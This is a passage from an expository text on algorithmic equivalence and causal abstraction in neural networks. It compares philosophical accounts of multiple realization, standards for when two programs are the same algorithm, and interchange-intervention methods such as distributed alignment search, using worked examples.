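Both accounts come from work on brains and bodies, so applying them to trained networks takes some extrapolation. Suppose two networks give the same answer to every input and differ in only one of the following ways.

**Random seed.** The seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and other random choices in training. It does nothing when the trained network runs, so neither side would count a difference in seed alone. But two seeds almost always lead to different trained weights, and since the weights jointly produce the answers, Aizawa and Gillett would count two realizations at the level of weights. For Polger and Shapiro, the count would depend on what the weights do. If both networks follow one procedure with slightly different numbers, they are a single realization, like the two spring-driven watches. If the seeds led to different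 procedures, as Zhong and colleagues found can happen, they may be two. Similarly, Aizawa and Gillett could count every successful simulated lobster circuit as a separate realization of the rhythm, while Polger and Shapiro would count only as many realizations as there are different ways of producing it.

**Neuron order.** Both sides would count a network and its reordered copy as one realization, because a neuron's place in the list doesn't affect the network's output. A description that leaves out the order fits every reordered copy, but Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, reject inferring from this kind of fact that a function has many realizers. Physicists leave out many details when they describe how a ball accelerates down a slope, and nobody concludes that the acceleration has many realizers.

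**Rotation of activations.** Two neurons have activations a and b, and the next layer computes 2a + b. An engineer can rotate the pair, replacing the activations with

a′ = 0.6a − 0.8b and b′ = 0.8a + 0.6b

and change the next layer so that it computes 0.4a′ + 2.2b′. Multiplying this out gives 2a + b again, for all values of a and b. When a is 5 and b is 0, for instance, the rotated activations are 3 and 4, and both versions output 10. The trick works here because the next layer only takes a weighted sum. It generally fails if the network first applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

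The change in the weights compensates for the change in the activations, as area compensates for length in the wires. Aizawa and Gillett would therefore count two realizations at the level of individual neurons. Polger and Shapiro would probably count one, since both versions take a weighted sum of the same two quantities and differ only in how they spread the quantities over the neurons. But a researcher who studies single neurons has some reason to count two. Setting the first neuron to zero reduces the output from 10 to 0 in the original network, but only to 8.8 in the rotated one. Any theory of when a network implements an algorithm has to specify whether it allows such rotations when matching activations to the algorithm's variables.

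**Operation.** One network multiplies two numbers x and y directly. Another squares their sum and their difference and uses the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

to get the same product. Both sides would count two realizations. The operations are different in kind and each is responsible for the product in its network, so this pair is much like the lever and the rack and pinion. It is also the pair to which Shapiro's dilemma applies most directly. The networks compute one function, but to say that they also run one algorithm, someone would have to find an informative generalization about how both arrive at the product.

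The two sides agree about neuron order and operation but disagree about rotations, and about random seeds that lead to different weights but the same procedure. In both disputed cases, the networks use different numbers in the same way, and people who ask whether two networks run the same algorithm usually want to ignore such differences. Polger and Shapiro's stricter test suits that question better. Aizawa and Gillett's test suits an engineer who needs to know whether the same edit to particular weights will work in both networks.

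### Relevance depends on the function

With either test, a researcher can take the differences between two mechanisms one at a time and find out, often by experiment, whether each plays a part in producing the function. This doesn't require the common scale that the grain argument couldn't provide, so nobody has to decide whether "lever" is as coarse a description as "corkscrew". Checking differences this way also provides a better defence of Bechtel and Mundale's argument against the case of the reordered network, because it explains why the order of the neurons doesn't matter without requiring a matching difference in behaviour.

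But whether a difference counts can change with the function. If a corkscrew also has to weigh less than 50 grams, the metal it is made of becomes relevant. The two modular addition networks can be two realizations of computing the right sum, but not of producing a particular pattern of logits, since only one of them produces that pattern.

Rotation can become relevant in the same way. Suppose the networks must also work on hardware that rounds every activation to the nearest multiple of 5. Rounding leaves the original activations, 5 and 0, unchanged, so the output is still 10. The rotated activations, 3 and 4, both become 5, and the output rises to 13.

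## When two procedures are the same algorithm

The same question arises for ordinary computer programs. People disagree about whether two programs are the same algorithm even though anyone can read every line and follow each step as the programs run, so missing facts aren't the reason. The logician Yiannis Moschovakis remarks in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* that the people who create and study algorithms have no generally accepted definition of an algorithm.

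The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 48 and 18 it is 6. One program finds it by dividing the larger number by the smaller, keeping the smaller number and the remainder, and repeating until the remainder is zero. Another program repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until one of them is zero.

| By division | By subtraction |
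|---|---|
| (48, 18) → (18, 12) | (48, 18) → (30, 18) → (12, 18) |
| (18, 12) → (12, 6) | (12, 18) → (12, 6) |
| (12, 6) → (6, 0) | (12, 6) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) |

The first program makes three divisions and the second makes five subtractions. The subtractions fall into groups of 2, 1 and 2, because 18 goes into 48 twice, 12 into 18 once and 6 into 12 twice. Most people would call either program Euclid's algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) notes that people asked for Euclid's algorithm usually give the division version, although Euclid used subtraction.

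### Four standards of sameness

The loosest standard is functional equivalence, which requires only the same outputs. The two programs meet it, since both find the greatest common divisor of any pair of numbers. But this standard ignores how a program gets from input to output. *A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) gives the example of finding the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points of a network. A fast method and a program that tries every possibility have the same outputs, but hardly anyone would call them the same algorithm.

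A stricter standard requires the steps to match. Computer scientists make this precise with a bisimulation, which pairs states of one program with states of the other. It must pair the starting states for each input, and it may pair two states only if they look the same to an observer. Whenever either program can step from a paired state to a new one, the other must be able to step from the matching state to one paired with the new state. Two programs are bisimilar if such a pairing exists. Simulation, an earlier notion, requires only that one program can match the other's steps. *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (Milner, 1971) treats programs as equivalent if each simulates the other, and calls the resulting groups "approximations to the algorithms" that their members express.

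If each step of one program must match exactly one step of the other, the two Euclidean programs don't match, because one finishes in three steps and the other in five. A weaker version allows several steps, or none, to match a single step, as long as the observer sees no difference. The result depends on what the observer can see. If the observer sees the numbers only when a division is complete, the state (30, 18) is an unfinished division of 48 by 18, so it pairs with (48, 18), and the programs match. If the observer sees every pair of numbers, they don't match, because the division program never reaches (30, 18). If the observer sees only the final answer, any two programs that always finish with the same answers match, which makes this standard no stricter than functional equivalence.

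The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a third standard, complexity equivalence, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). It also considers how the number of steps changes with the input, but ignores the total, which depends on the machine. Under this standard, we can replace a fixed series of steps with one larger step that does the same work, but we can't replace a loop that runs more times for some inputs than for others. The two Euclidean programs look similar on 48 and 18, but for 1,000 and 1 the first makes one division and the second makes 1,000 subtractions. If every division takes the same time, they are different algorithms by this standard.

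The strictest of the four requires two programs to have identical code except for variable names, so renaming *a* and *b* to *x* and *y* makes no difference. The Euclidean programs clearly fail this requirement, as do two programs that differ only in the order of two unrelated instructions.

The two Euclidean programs are therefore one algorithm under the loosest standard and two under the strictest. Under standards in between, the answer depends on what counts as a step. If a division counts as a single step, regardless of how a program carries it out, both programs take the same three steps. If each subtraction counts as a step, the second program takes five steps that the first does not.

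The difference between the division and subtraction programs can also disappear. Blass and colleagues consider a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) that writes each number as a row of strokes. The most natural way to divide on this machine is to subtract repeatedly, so someone who wrote the division program for it would end up with the subtraction program.

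### The case against a single standard

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that holds between two programs exactly when they express the same algorithm. An equivalence relation sorts programs into separate groups and must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, A must be the same as C. Blass and colleagues argue that no such relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". They consider only programs that work in small, fully determined steps without outside interaction. This strengthens their argument, because a relation that worked for all programs would also have to work for these.

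Their first group of cases concerns disagreements between competent people. One variant of Euclid's algorithm replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, so the variant keeps 6 instead of 12. It goes from (48, 18) to (18, 6) to (6, 0) in two divisions. The original passes through (18, 12), so grouping steps can't make the variant match it. People still call the variant Euclid's algorithm, and they also use the name for a version that divides polynomials instead of whole numbers.

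Another program keeps both original numbers and a candidate for their greatest common divisor. If the candidate doesn't divide one of the originals, the remainder becomes the new candidate. Blass and colleagues think this is a different algorithm because it uses a different idea, though they don't guarantee that "the same idea" has a clear meaning. On 48 and 18, the candidates are 48, 18, 12 and 6, the same numbers that appear in Euclid's algorithm. But on 13 and 8, Euclid's algorithm produces 13, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1, while this program skips the 2. So people may call two programs the same even though their intermediate numbers differ, or different even though the numbers agree on a particular example.

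Even one person may count two procedures as the same algorithm for one purpose and as different algorithms for another. Suppose a program Q turns one text into another, which a program P then processes. We could run Q once, store its whole output and give it to P. Or we could store almost nothing and run Q again whenever P needs another character. If P and Q each run in time proportional to the length of their input, storing the output keeps the total time proportional to the length too, but may need a lot of memory. Rerunning Q needs very little memory, but the total time can grow with the square of the length. An engineer working with a small device has to treat these as different algorithms, but with plenty of time and memory, the same engineer can treat the choice as an implementation detail.

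The last group of cases is about transitivity. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (placing each paper where it belongs among those already sorted) and merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort, which almost everyone considers a different algorithm. Renaming variables can cause the same problem. A new name seems harmless, but if repeated renaming gradually makes the names as long as a novel, the computer has to do a lot of extra work to tell them apart.

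These chains show that the everyday notion is vague, but a precise replacement could still be useful. We could choose a boundary and accept that it is partly arbitrary. When a program has to sort any number of papers, the growth of its running time suggests a boundary. With any fixed stack size, the time to sort *n* papers grows roughly as *n* log *n*, as in mergesort, whereas the time for insertion sort grows as *n*². Blass and colleagues note that the chain from mergesort reaches insertion sort only if the number of papers is fixed. But a network that adds modulo 59 has a fixed set of inputs, so we can't use growth in running time to draw a boundary.

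They also expect that any worthwhile notion of sameness will suit a particular purpose and that different purposes will need different notions, which is harder to dispute. Bechtel and Mundale reached much the same view about comparing brain states.

### Attempts to define an algorithm

*What Is an Algorithm?* (Moschovakis, 2000) argues that an algorithm is a mathematical object in its own right, not a machine. Standard mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. A machine that runs it has to sort the left half first, the right half first, or both at once, so many machines have an equal claim to be mergesort. But the usual proof that mergesort needs at most about *n* log₂ *n* comparisons doesn't depend on which machine is chosen, because it uses only the equations that define the procedure.

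Moschovakis therefore identifies an algorithm with a system of such equations, understood as a mathematical structure rather than as text. In Moschovakis's lecture *Algorithms and implementations*, Euclid's algorithm is a single equation, where rem(*a*, *b*) is the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*:

gcd(*a*, *b*) = *b* if rem(*a*, *b*) = 0, and otherwise gcd(*b*, rem(*a*, *b*))

On this theory, an algorithm is always relative to a set of given operations. Here the remainder is one of them, so the equation doesn't include steps for finding it. If subtraction were given instead, the equations would be different. Two systems of equations are the same algorithm if we can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and relabeling the values. Moschovakis admits that this is very strict, since a program that calculates a value twice is a different algorithm from one that calculates it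 once and reuses it. He thinks the theory also needs looser relations that ignore such improvements.

Gurevich's rival theory, which Blass and colleagues used for their examples, describes an algorithm by its states and the steps between them. *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*, by Börger and Schewe, reports Moschovakis's objection that Gurevich's theory doesn't cover recursive algorithms such as mergesort, and extends the theory to include them. So the two theories differed even in which procedures they covered.

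Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, starts from programs instead. He defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it, much as Gottlob Frege defined the number 42 as the collection of all sets with 42 members. To form these sets, Yanofsky lists changes that leave a program essentially the same, such as swapping the order of two unrelated processes, or running a loop one time fewer and carrying out the last round separately. These choices are reasonable and give the collection of algorithms a tidy mathematical structure. But Yanofsky says that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision", and that other people could allow more changes or fewer. He also restricts the definition to a class of programs that can't compute every computable function.

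Both definitions are precise because each depends on a choice that isn't determined by the programs. Moschovakis has to specify which operations are given, and Yanofsky has to specify which changes are harmless. Later proposals require similar choices. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) identifies an algorithm with a set of records of its execution, which requires deciding what goes into a record. *On the Formalization of the Notion of an Algorithm* (Middelburg, 2024) defines three equivalence relations instead of one.

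Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between programs that compute the same function. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and every rule must preserve the outputs of all programs. Each chain is measured by the length of the shortest description of its most complicated rule, and the distance is the smallest such length over all chains. Replacing a subroutine with another that computes the same function gives a program whose distance from the original is at most the distance between the subroutines, plus a constant. So two versions of Euclid's algorithm that differ only in their division routine are close if the routines are close.

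This fits the intuition that sameness comes in degrees, but it has practical drawbacks. The distance has no upper limit. For a function with infinitely many inputs, no procedure can calculate or even approximate the distance, not even a hypothetical one that could tell which programs eventually stop. A distance also doesn't determine how close two procedures must be to count as the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues had already said that even with a reasonable measure of distance, the best way to group programs would depend on what the grouping was for.

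### Strong equivalence

Pylyshyn asked what makes a psychological model correct. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent if it also produces them by the same algorithm. He held that strong equivalence makes sense only relative to a functional architecture, the set of primitive operations that a system can carry out directly. Anything built from several primitives is part of the algorithm. How the system carries out a primitive belongs to a lower level of description, such as biology.

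Pylyshyn's example was looking up an entry in a table. If a computer can go straight to a stored item when given its name, the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the table. A Turing machine can imitate each step of this method, but because it has to move along its tape, the number of steps grows as the square of the number of stored items. Pylyshyn said that the Turing machine runs a program that imitates another architecture, and that only the imitated architecture runs the lookup algorithm directly.

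The same reasoning applies to Euclid's algorithm. On a machine with division as a primitive, the first program takes three steps for 48 and 18. On a machine that has only subtraction, division is a loop, and under complexity equivalence we can't count that loop as a single step. Pylyshyn's standard therefore restricts which steps we may group together, whereas under bisimulation the grouping depends on what we choose to let the observer see.

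Much of the evidence about which algorithm people use comes from timing. In *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. One uses a separate equation to calculate the time, while in the other the time follows from the number of operations needed to produce the response. Psychologists would prefer the second because it explains the delay by how the response is produced. Researchers also ask people to think aloud and study the mistakes people make. Children's subtraction errors, for instance, led researchers to propose that this seemingly simple skill involves many small rules.

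This evidence can show that an operation isn't primitive by revealing steps inside it, but it can't show that the analysis has gone far enough, because a better experiment might reveal smaller steps. Pylyshyn accepted this and called primitiveness a "theory-relative notion". He also said that complexity equivalence is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. Complexity equivalence is sometimes stricter than ordinary usage, since it separates two programs that search the same list in different orders, even though many theorists count them as one algorithm.

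*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a more basic objection, that timing and similar evidence can't decide between computational models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. This would be a problem for anyone who combines strong equivalence with multiple realizability. If the brain could carry out the same primitive operation by several methods that take different times, a longer delay might come from a slower method rather than an extra step.

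### Primitive operations in networks

Timing is of little use for comparing the algorithms of most neural networks. A network that adds modulo 59 carries out the same number of multiplications and additions for every input, so 58 + 57 takes as long as 1 + 1. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering are a partial exception, since they can write more for a harder problem, but they still compute each token through a largely fixed sequence of layers.

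Choosing the primitive operations is a bigger problem. Attention might seem a natural primitive in a transformer because it is a distinct part of the architecture. A network without attention would have to get the same effect from other operations. By Pylyshyn's reasoning, that network would be imitating the transformer's architecture, so the two couldn't both run an algorithm that uses attention as a single step.

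If researchers chose smaller operations that both networks have, such as multiplying and adding individual numbers, almost any difference in size would produce a different algorithm. A layer with 256 neurons does more multiplications than one with 128, even if both calculate the same useful quantity. Larger operations avoid this problem, but they may hide what we want to compare. Pylyshyn quotes a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who studied human problem solving, that the essential work may take place inside an operation the analyst treats as basic. For example, treating "combine the two inputs into their sum" as a basic operation would hide how a network adds.

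Even a complete record of a network's activations doesn't determine which variables the algorithm uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a system that has four inputs, each 0 or 1. In one description, the system checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two results agree. Another description keeps the first check but replaces the second with a variable that holds the final answer, calculated from all four inputs. The output copies that variable.

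We can convert the values in either description into those of the other without losing information, but the two descriptions differ in which changes count as basic. Suppose a researcher uses the second description to reverse the result of the first check while leaving the stored answer alone. In the first description, this change reverses both checks at once, so they still agree or disagree as before and the output doesn't change. Geiger and colleagues conclude that how we divide a system into variables depends on which primitive operations we allow. They define implementation through causal abstraction, which compares the effects of interventions on a system and on a simpler model, but they deliberately leave open what counts as an algorithm. A researcher who claims that two networks with different architectures run the same algorithm has to specify which operations count as single steps,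 and then find those operations in both networks.

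## Causal abstraction: what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

A network can produce the same outputs as an algorithm without implementing it. Some early accounts of computation also required the system's internal states to correspond to the algorithm's states as both run. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that many philosophers came to think this was still too easy to satisfy. Under causal abstraction, an algorithm correctly describes a network only if it also predicts the effects of interventions, which change the network's internal values in the middle of a run.

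### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism that calculates its value from those of other variables. The standard example is an algorithm for the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to test abstract reasoning. Given two pairs of objects, the task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both.

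The obvious algorithm has seven variables, each either 0 or 1. The inputs are A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄. B₁ is 1 if A₁ equals A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ equals A₄, and the answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ equals B₂. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0.

An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B₁ to 0 in this example and leave the inputs unchanged, C changes to 1. The model therefore also determines what would happen under conditions that never arise in a normal run. A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs, and its weights determine the mechanisms.

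### Translating between two models

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail can both be right about one system. Their answer, which they called an exact transformation, uses two translations. One, τ (tau), converts each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The other, ω (omega), converts interventions. In the version that Geiger, Harding and Icard use for models without randomness, the condition is

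τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. L is the low-level model, such as a network, and H is the high-level model, such as an algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, carry it out on the algorithm and let that run. Both routes must lead to the same state. The translations must also reach every state and every intervention of the algorithm, so that each "what if" question about the algorithm has a counterpart in the network.

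The condition fails in an example from medical research. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that changed it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is thought to be harmful, and HDL, which is thought to be protective, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect that a model could predict, and Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that any causal model of heart disease has to treat LDL and HDL separately. A coarse description can thus be false, not just vague, and the rule about keeping the grain constant gave no way to detect this.

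In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) objected that an exact transformation can ignore essential differences between two models, while abstraction should ignore only inessential ones. The original condition for an exact transformation compares probabilities, so a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a real difference. The translation of interventions is also chosen separately from the translation of states, so it can pair interventions that have little in common. They proposed a series of stricter definitions in which the translation of states determines the translation of interventions.

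Beckers and Halpern use an election to show why it matters which interventions are allowed. There are 99 voters, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. A coarse model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33. This works as long as the only interventions are on the advertisements. But if someone can also make voter 3 vote yes, no intervention on the group's total corresponds to this, because the total still depends on the other 32 votes. The coarse model is therefore accurate for a campaign manager but inadequate for someone who can bribe individual voters. Beckers and Halpern accept that what counts as inessential is partly "in the eye of the beholder".

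### Grouping variables

Constructive abstraction is the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic kind of causal abstraction and as particularly useful for AI models. Each variable of the algorithm has its own group of low-level variables, and the groups do not overlap. The algorithm leaves out any low-level variables that belong to no group. For each group, a function converts the low-level values into a value of the algorithm's variable. The groups and functions make up the alignment map, which determines τ and ω. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if τ and ω satisfy the condition for an exact transformation.

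Geiger, Harding and Icard demonstrate this with a small network for hierarchical equality whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. Every neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first layer compares the two inputs in each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

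The second layer combines these comparisons:

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = h₁ + h₂, g₄ = h₃ + h₄

The output is

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

When both pairs match, every neuron is 0 and so is the output. When only one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. When neither matches, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. An output of 0 therefore means "yes" and 0.01 means "no".

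The alignment map pairs A₁ to A₄ with the four inputs. It pairs B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and gives B₁ the value 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. It pairs B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. C is 1 if the output is 0 or less. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

We can test the map with activation patching, which this literature calls an interchange intervention. The base is the input of the run we change, and the source is the input that supplies the new values. Here the base is (1, 1, 0, 1), and we replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source (1, 0, 0, 1).

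| Run | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | no |
| Source, (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | yes |

The algorithm predicts this. The first pair doesn't match in the source, so the translated intervention sets B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0 on the base input, so C becomes 1.

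This test is a little weak because the swap also changed the base's answer to the source's. The source (0, 1, 1, 1) gives a stronger test. Its first pair differs and its second pair matches, so its answer is "no", like the base's. But copying its h₁ and h₂ into the base produces the first-layer activations (0, 1, 0, 1) and changes the answer to "yes", as the algorithm predicts, even though neither input gives that answer.

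For a network this small, a computer can try every combination. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, worked through a larger version of the example with three possible shapes, which gives 81 inputs. There are 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 of a base with two sources, one for each pair. They used code to confirm that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

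They also show that any alignment map of this kind amounts to three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the small network, dropping the second layer leaves nine of the 13 variables, and merging each pair of first-layer neurons leaves seven, as many as the algorithm has. Merging values then combines (1, 0) and (0, 1), which record which input was larger, into the single value "different".

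The map works only for activations that the network produces. On any input, at least one of h₁ and h₂ is 0. Suppose we force both to 5 while the network processes (1, 1, 1, 1). They are equal, so by the map's rule the first pair matches and the answer should still be "yes". But the output rises from 0 to 0.1, which means "no". Beckers and Halpern's definition requires an alignment map to cover every possible value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow it to leave some out, and in practice they restrict it to values that some input produces. Leaving values out allows many more algorithms to describe networks, but the descriptions can be wrong when a network is in an unusual internal state.

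### Choosing different variables first

Constructive abstraction groups a system's existing variables, and sometimes no group matches the variable we need. In the alternative description of the four-input system, D₁ records whether the first pair matches and D₂ holds the final answer. D₂ alone can't represent B₂, but we can recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a one-to-one change of variables a translation.

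A translation can make interventions more complicated. We can set B₁ to 1 in the original algorithm by replacing one mechanism with a constant. To get the same effect in the system with D₁ and D₂, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also rewrite D₂'s mechanism to check only whether the last two inputs match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They present this as a necessary condition, so others can add requirements, such as limits on the allowed translations. Without any limits, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. They acknowledge that many people would deny that the system with D₁ and D₂ runs the original algorithm, even though a translation connects the two.

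For neural networks, the most important translations are rotations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that should output "yes" only when both of its inputs, each 0 or 1, are 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two activations, adds them, and outputs "yes" if the sum is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs.

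Suppose we guess that the first neuron holds the first input. On the input (0, 1), the activations are about −0.34 and 0.94. On (1, 1), the first activation is about 0.60. If the guess is right, copying this value into the run on (0, 1) should make the first input count as 1 and change the answer to "yes". But the total is 1.54 and the answer is still "no". The second neuron doesn't hold the first input either, because each activation mixes the two inputs. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, though, the two new coordinates are exactly the two inputs. Copying the first coordinate, then rotating forward again before the network continues, changes the answer to "yes" as predicted, so the network computes with the two inputs separately, though not in separate neurons.

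### Finding the algorithm in a trained network

In a trained network, unlike one built by hand, a researcher has to search for the angle. Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed a method for this called distributed alignment search.

The researcher first writes down a candidate algorithm and chooses a layer, then uses the algorithm to generate training examples. Each example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs and the answer the algorithm would give after values from the sources are swapped in. The method rotates the layer's activations, replaces some of the new coordinates with those from a source, rotates back and lets the network finish. If the answer is wrong, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train networks) changes the rotation slightly, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this as a "what-then-where"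 strategy, since the researcher specifies the algorithm before searching for its location. The method can therefore reject a bad candidate but can't suggest a better one.

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Geiger, Wu and colleagues treat a score below 100% as approximate abstraction. Their measure averages over swaps, but *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, uses the largest disagreement instead, so a single bad failure counts however rare it is.

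Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, representing each object as a random list of numbers. The network solved the task perfectly, even for objects absent from its training data. They then tested whether the network implemented each of three algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. The first computes whether the two objects in each pair match. The second computes this only for the first pair, and the third only stores the identity of the first object. Both leave the rest to the final step. The table gives the best scores for the network's first layer, where guessing would score about 0.50.

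| What the algorithm works out first | Learned rotation | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

No grouping of single neurons that they tried came close to the first algorithm, but a rotation revealed it. The search covered only groups of neighbouring neurons, which explains how the grouping closest to the rotation could beat the search's best result. Some untested grouping might therefore have scored above 0.73, but it would have to score much higher to match the rotation. The result also shows that the method can distinguish algorithms that behave identically, since the third one gives the right answer to every input and still fits no better than chance.

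The perfect score of 1.00 is the best of three runs, measured on the same interventions that the method used to find the rotation. Later work such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores alignments on interventions kept out of the search. The perfect score also came from a layer of 16 neurons in which the two variables had eight coordinates each, filling the whole layer. With two coordinates each, the score was still 0.97, and with one each it was 0.88. In the second and third layers, the score never rose above 0.67, perhaps because the network had already combined the two results.

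A flexible search might also produce a good score from a network that contains no such algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested this by running the search on untrained networks, which answered at chance. The score also stayed at chance when the layers were small. It rose only when they were far larger than the input, which gave the search many random mechanisms to choose from. The trained network's layers were not that large, so the test supports the result there, but it also suggests that a good score from a very wide network could be misleading.

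The method has since become more flexible. The original version required researchers to try different numbers of coordinates for each variable, which is slow in a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number during the search, and applied it to the language model Alpaca. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version that allows reversible functions other than rotations and sets aside some coordinates for activity that does not affect the behaviour in question.

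### When two circuits share an algorithm

We can extend this to two networks by saying that their circuits share an algorithm, at a given level, if a single high-level model is an abstraction of both under admissible alignment maps. The high-level model sets the level. The two maps may differ, so the networks don't need the same number of neurons or even the same architecture. We have to decide which maps are admissible and apply the same limits to both networks. The definition also requires us to name the algorithm, a requirement that Sun and Toneva's interpretive equivalence is designed to avoid.

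For example, suppose we replace the first layer of the hand-built network. The original neurons respond when the inputs in a pair differ, so we call the original the difference network. In the new one, the match network, the neurons for the first pair are ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which responds when both inputs are 1, and ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which responds when both are 0. The second pair gets two neurons of the same kind, and all the later weights stay the same. They still work because they only check whether the two pairs had the same result, which doesn't depend on whether the neurons respond to differences or to matches.

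| First pair of inputs | Difference network | Match network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The algorithm with B₁ and B₂ is a constructive abstraction of both networks. The alignment maps are opposites, because a pair of equal activations means "match" in one network and "differ" in the other. Copying activations directly from one network to the other would therefore give wrong answers, but translating them through B₁ and B₂ would give correct ones.

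Suppose we refine the algorithm so that B₁ records whether the inputs match, the first is larger, or the second is larger. This model still abstracts the difference network, but not the match network, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce identical activations, so no map could distinguish them. A different refinement, which distinguishes two 1s from two 0s, fits only the match network. The two networks therefore share an algorithm at the coarser level but implement different algorithms at a finer one.

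Interchange intervention accuracy would not have revealed this difference, because it compares only final answers, and the answer never depends on which input is larger. The alignment map fails because one set of activations would need two meanings. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that abstraction doesn't hold for an alignment when this happens. A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears when the algorithm includes distinctions that don't affect the output.

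These networks also challenge Bechtel and Mundale's claim that states pair up one to one when we describe them at the same grain. The two networks have the same outputs on all 16 inputs, down to the 0.01, even though their circuits differ in more than the order of their neurons. Their behaviour can differ on other inputs. On (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), the difference network correctly answers "yes", while the match network answers "no" because its first two neurons respond only to matching 0s and 1s. Whether the pairing holds in this case therefore depends on which inputs we include.

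Causal abstraction also supplies part of the scale that Aizawa could not find. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that if an algorithm is an exact transformation of a network, and a simpler model is an exact transformation of the algorithm, then the simpler model is also an exact transformation of the network. We can therefore order models from fine to coarse, with the network at one end and a model that contains only inputs and outputs at the other. This puts function and mechanism in the same series, so nobody has to compare a psychological scale with a neural one. The order is only partial, because the two refinements of B₁ are both finer than the original algorithm but neither is finer than the other.

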